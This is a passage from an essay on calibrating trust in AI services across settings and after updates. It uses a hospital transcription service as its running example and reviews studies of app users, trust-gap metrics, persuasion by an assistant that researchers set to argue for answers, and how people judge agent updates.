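The word "relevant" in the second premise matters because if every condition had to match, evidence from one setting would never apply to another. The estimate of 6.2% for consultations used error rates that the company could have measured outside the clinic. The calculation corrected for the clinic's different mix of quiet and noisy recordings, but it still assumed that the error rate for each kind of recording would be the same in the clinic. That assumption might be wrong if the clinic's recordings are full of the names of medicines. The premise should therefore say that evidence supports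 trust in a new setting to the extent that there is reason to think the remaining differences don't matter.

The third premise is true of nearly every hosted service. The transcription company may switch to a new model. The hospital may also open a children's ward, hire doctors with different accents or start prescribing a new medicine, and any of these can affect accuracy even if the service stays the same.

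An old test of an AI service can still be useful even if the service may have changed since. If there is a 5% chance each month of an unannounced change that makes the test misleading, the chance that the test still applies is 0.95^6, or 74%, after six months and 54% after a year. That may be good enough for shopping lists but not for medical records. The test could stay useful for much longer if the company reliably announced every change and a hospital using the service kept track of its own changes.

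Renewing the justification can therefore take little work. Sometimes it only means reading a list of changes and finding nothing relevant. After a change of model, it should mean checking a new sample of consultations against what people said. Amugongo and colleagues similarly recommend periodic audits of their antibiotics tool and a way to return to the last stable version if an update makes the tool less accurate.

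All this checking is compatible with an unquestioning attitude. A climber can inspect a rope before each climb and not think about it on the way up. Similarly, a hospital can check the service every month so that its doctors don't have to worry about it between checks.

### Can an approval ever be general?

Some competence carries over from one setting to another. A person who drives well in the suburbs can already steer and brake, and a service that transcribes English dictation accurately will probably cope with most of the words in a consultation. That is a good reason to try the service in the clinic and to spend less time testing ordinary words. But it doesn't show where the service will fail, just as the friend in San Francisco could control the car well and still drove the wrong way.

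In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) describe a prototype that estimates how far people should trust a chatbot. They designed it to start from a general benchmark score when it had no evidence about the task. After 15 sessions on hiring, finance and law, they counted this starting point among the design's faults, because the benchmark was not evidence about the task at hand. Their study was small, assessed their own design, and did not measure how misleading benchmarks usually are.

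Another objection is that institutions can vouch for a service in many settings at once. Patients rarely test their doctors. They have what Manzini and colleagues call "confidence", which comes from beliefs about licences, professional rules and laws, and does not require knowledge of a particular doctor's motives. A patient could reasonably have the same confidence in a transcription service that the hospital has approved.

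Most people have to rely on an institution's approval of an AI service because they lack the time and data to evaluate it themselves. The institution then has to justify that trust. If a hospital approved a service after trying it only on dictated letters, a patient may reasonably trust the service, but its consultation notes may still be poor. An institution's approval is most useful when the institution specifies which uses it covers and would find out if the service got worse.

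The most serious objection to strict contextualism is that it would make general approval impossible. No two consultations are exactly alike, so if trust depended on every detail of the context, a regulator would have to approve the service again for each patient.

An approval can cover a range of conditions. Regulators approve medicines for particular illnesses and doses, not for individual patients. Similarly, a regulator could approve the transcription service for consultations in English with up to three speakers, provided that a doctor checks every draft. The range doesn't need to be divided further if doing so wouldn't change anybody's decision. For example, the service wouldn't need separate approvals for Mondays and Tuesdays if it got 6.0% of words wrong on Mondays and 6.1% on Tuesdays.

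A broad approval can cover situations that its holder is not ready for. The friend's driving licence was valid in San Francisco, although he was not ready to drive there. But without licences, everyone who lent out a car would have to examine the driver from scratch. After the near-accident, the car's owner adopted a sensible arrangement, accepting the licence as a minimum and adding a local restriction based on experience.

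### Birdwatchers who trust an app and check it anyway

Most research on trust in AI takes place in laboratories, with people who have never used the system before. For *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues instead interviewed 20 regular users of Merlin, a free app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They asked the users how they decided whether to believe the app, and whether they would use it in two imaginary situations with more at stake.

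Nearly all the users trusted the bird identification app. Most thought it was right at least nine times out of ten, and many trusted it because they respected its developer, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. But they did not automatically accept its answers. They were more doubtful if it named a bird that was rare in the area, or one of the many small brown species that even experts confuse. Some compared their photograph with reference pictures or asked more experienced birdwatchers. A few ignored any answer they could not confirm.

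By Nguyen's definition, people who check every answer don't seem to trust the app. It might be more accurate to say that they trust it to suggest a likely bird but not to make the final identification. This is the same as the distinction between a draft and a medical record.

In one imaginary situation, a vet needs to know the species of a sick bird to treat it. Some users thought the app was worth trying, though one wanted to triple-check the answer. Others doubted that it would work. They pointed out that a bird a vet can't identify must be a hard case, that sick birds are often young, and that the developers had probably not trained the app on sick birds. The other situation was a game show with money at stake. Some users would use the app there only if they had to answer quickly, and otherwise preferred a field guide or other birdwatchers' advice. Others would choose the app if they had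 to identify a bird by its song, which is hard to look up in a book.

These users were therefore informally doing what the argument about context recommends, but they needed knowledge of birds to do it well. One beginner said the app had been perfect as far as they knew, but that they didn't know enough to notice mistakes. Many people who ask a chatbot about medicine or law also know too little to notice its mistakes.

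The study can't show how common any of this is. It included only active users, who presumably like the app, and people may not do at the vet's what they say they would.

### How trust changes after errors

Trust is calibrated when it matches how dependable the service is for the task and setting at hand. Ding and colleagues put this in numbers. They estimate a user's trust, H, mainly from how often the user accepts the system's output, and the system's trustworthiness, M, from evidence about the system. The gap is

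Δ = H − M.

The user trusts the system too much if Δ is above a chosen threshold, and too little if Δ is below the negative of that threshold. Both can do harm. A doctor who trusts a good transcription service too little to use it, for example, has less time for patients. But a Δ near zero doesn't prove that trust is well calibrated, because both estimates could be wrong in the same direction. In the prototype, M came from an observer's judgements, not from measurements of the chatbot's answers. Ding and colleagues concluded that a future version should compare the evidence directly instead of comparing two summary scores.

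*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people adjust their trust as they gain experience. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.5. The researchers had secretly told the assistant which answer to argue for. It was right on all of the first four questions in some groups and wrong on all four in others. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often it persuaded the student on that question.

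| Student's view on the fifth question | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students, some of whom had an assistant that was right half the time. The other two come from a larger experiment that assigned students at random. The difference there between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant. So students learned to discount a bad assistant only when someone told them the correct answers, and without that feedback even four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference.

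Even with feedback, the students did not adjust enough. When a question has only two possible answers, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because you can choose the opposite answer. Yet 61% of the unsure students accepted the fifth answer from an assistant that had been wrong four times. In the exit survey, students in that group rated the assistant as wrong very often (5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7).

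*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three such failures. After feedback, people may not change the opinion they report, may change it too little, or may change it but still rely on the system as before. The unsure students seem to be partly an example of the third. Feedback alone would not solve that problem, but a rule requiring them to check the answer might.

The 67% in the table is probably the most important figure for live services. It is the share of confident, correct students whom the assistant persuaded of a wrong answer after it had given them four good answers with feedback. When students had no feedback on those four answers, the share was 38%. The students with feedback had learned from experience that the assistant was reliable, so their trust was reasonable, but it misled them as soon as the assistant's behaviour changed.

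A real update would rarely change a service so abruptly, and few assistants are designed to mislead their users. The participants were psychology students with little at stake, and Jones and colleagues measured persuasion, which can depend on good arguments as well as trust. But people who ask a chatbot for advice often don't learn the correct answer for months, if ever, so in that respect real life is closer to the rows without feedback.

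When people notice an error, they may react strongly. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites a study in which obvious mistakes caused a sharp fall in trust, which later corrections partly repaired. Such reactions can leave trust badly calibrated, because the most obvious mistakes are not necessarily the most common or harmful. For example, a doctor may lose faith in a transcription service because it once produced a ridiculous sentence, but trust another that regularly leaves out the word "no".

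### Judging an update from one example

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) looked at whether people can tell a good update from a bad one. 280 people watched a software agent move around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. They corrected its moves, and the researchers' program then proposed an updated agent. The program chose the agent that best matched the corrections from a set trained in advance, rather than retraining the original. The chosen agent was sometimes worse than the original.

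The researchers told everyone that updates could make the agent better or worse. One group saw the old and new agents on the board where the group's members had given their corrections. Another saw them on the board where the two agents' scores differed most. Both groups then chose which agent to keep, and the researchers checked each choice against the agents' average scores on 18 boards.

When the update was harmful overall, people who had seen the original board chose correctly only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. Those who had seen the contrasting board did so 73% of the time. Seeing the original board helped people judge how the agent would do on that board. But it misled them about the others, as the second premise of the argument for renewal would predict.

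It is unclear how well this would work outside a simple game. To find the contrasting board, the researchers needed both agents' scores on many boards, so someone had already done the evaluation. A single striking example can also favour the version that is worse on average.

Still, a transcription company could use the idea when it announces an update, by showing each customer some recordings that the old and new versions transcribe differently. If the customer is a hospital, it should supply the recordings itself, because the company might choose ones that make the update look good, or use dictated letters when the doctors need to know how well the service transcribes consultations. The hospital should also compare both versions on a random sample, because the disagreements would show how the service had changed but not how often the change mattered.
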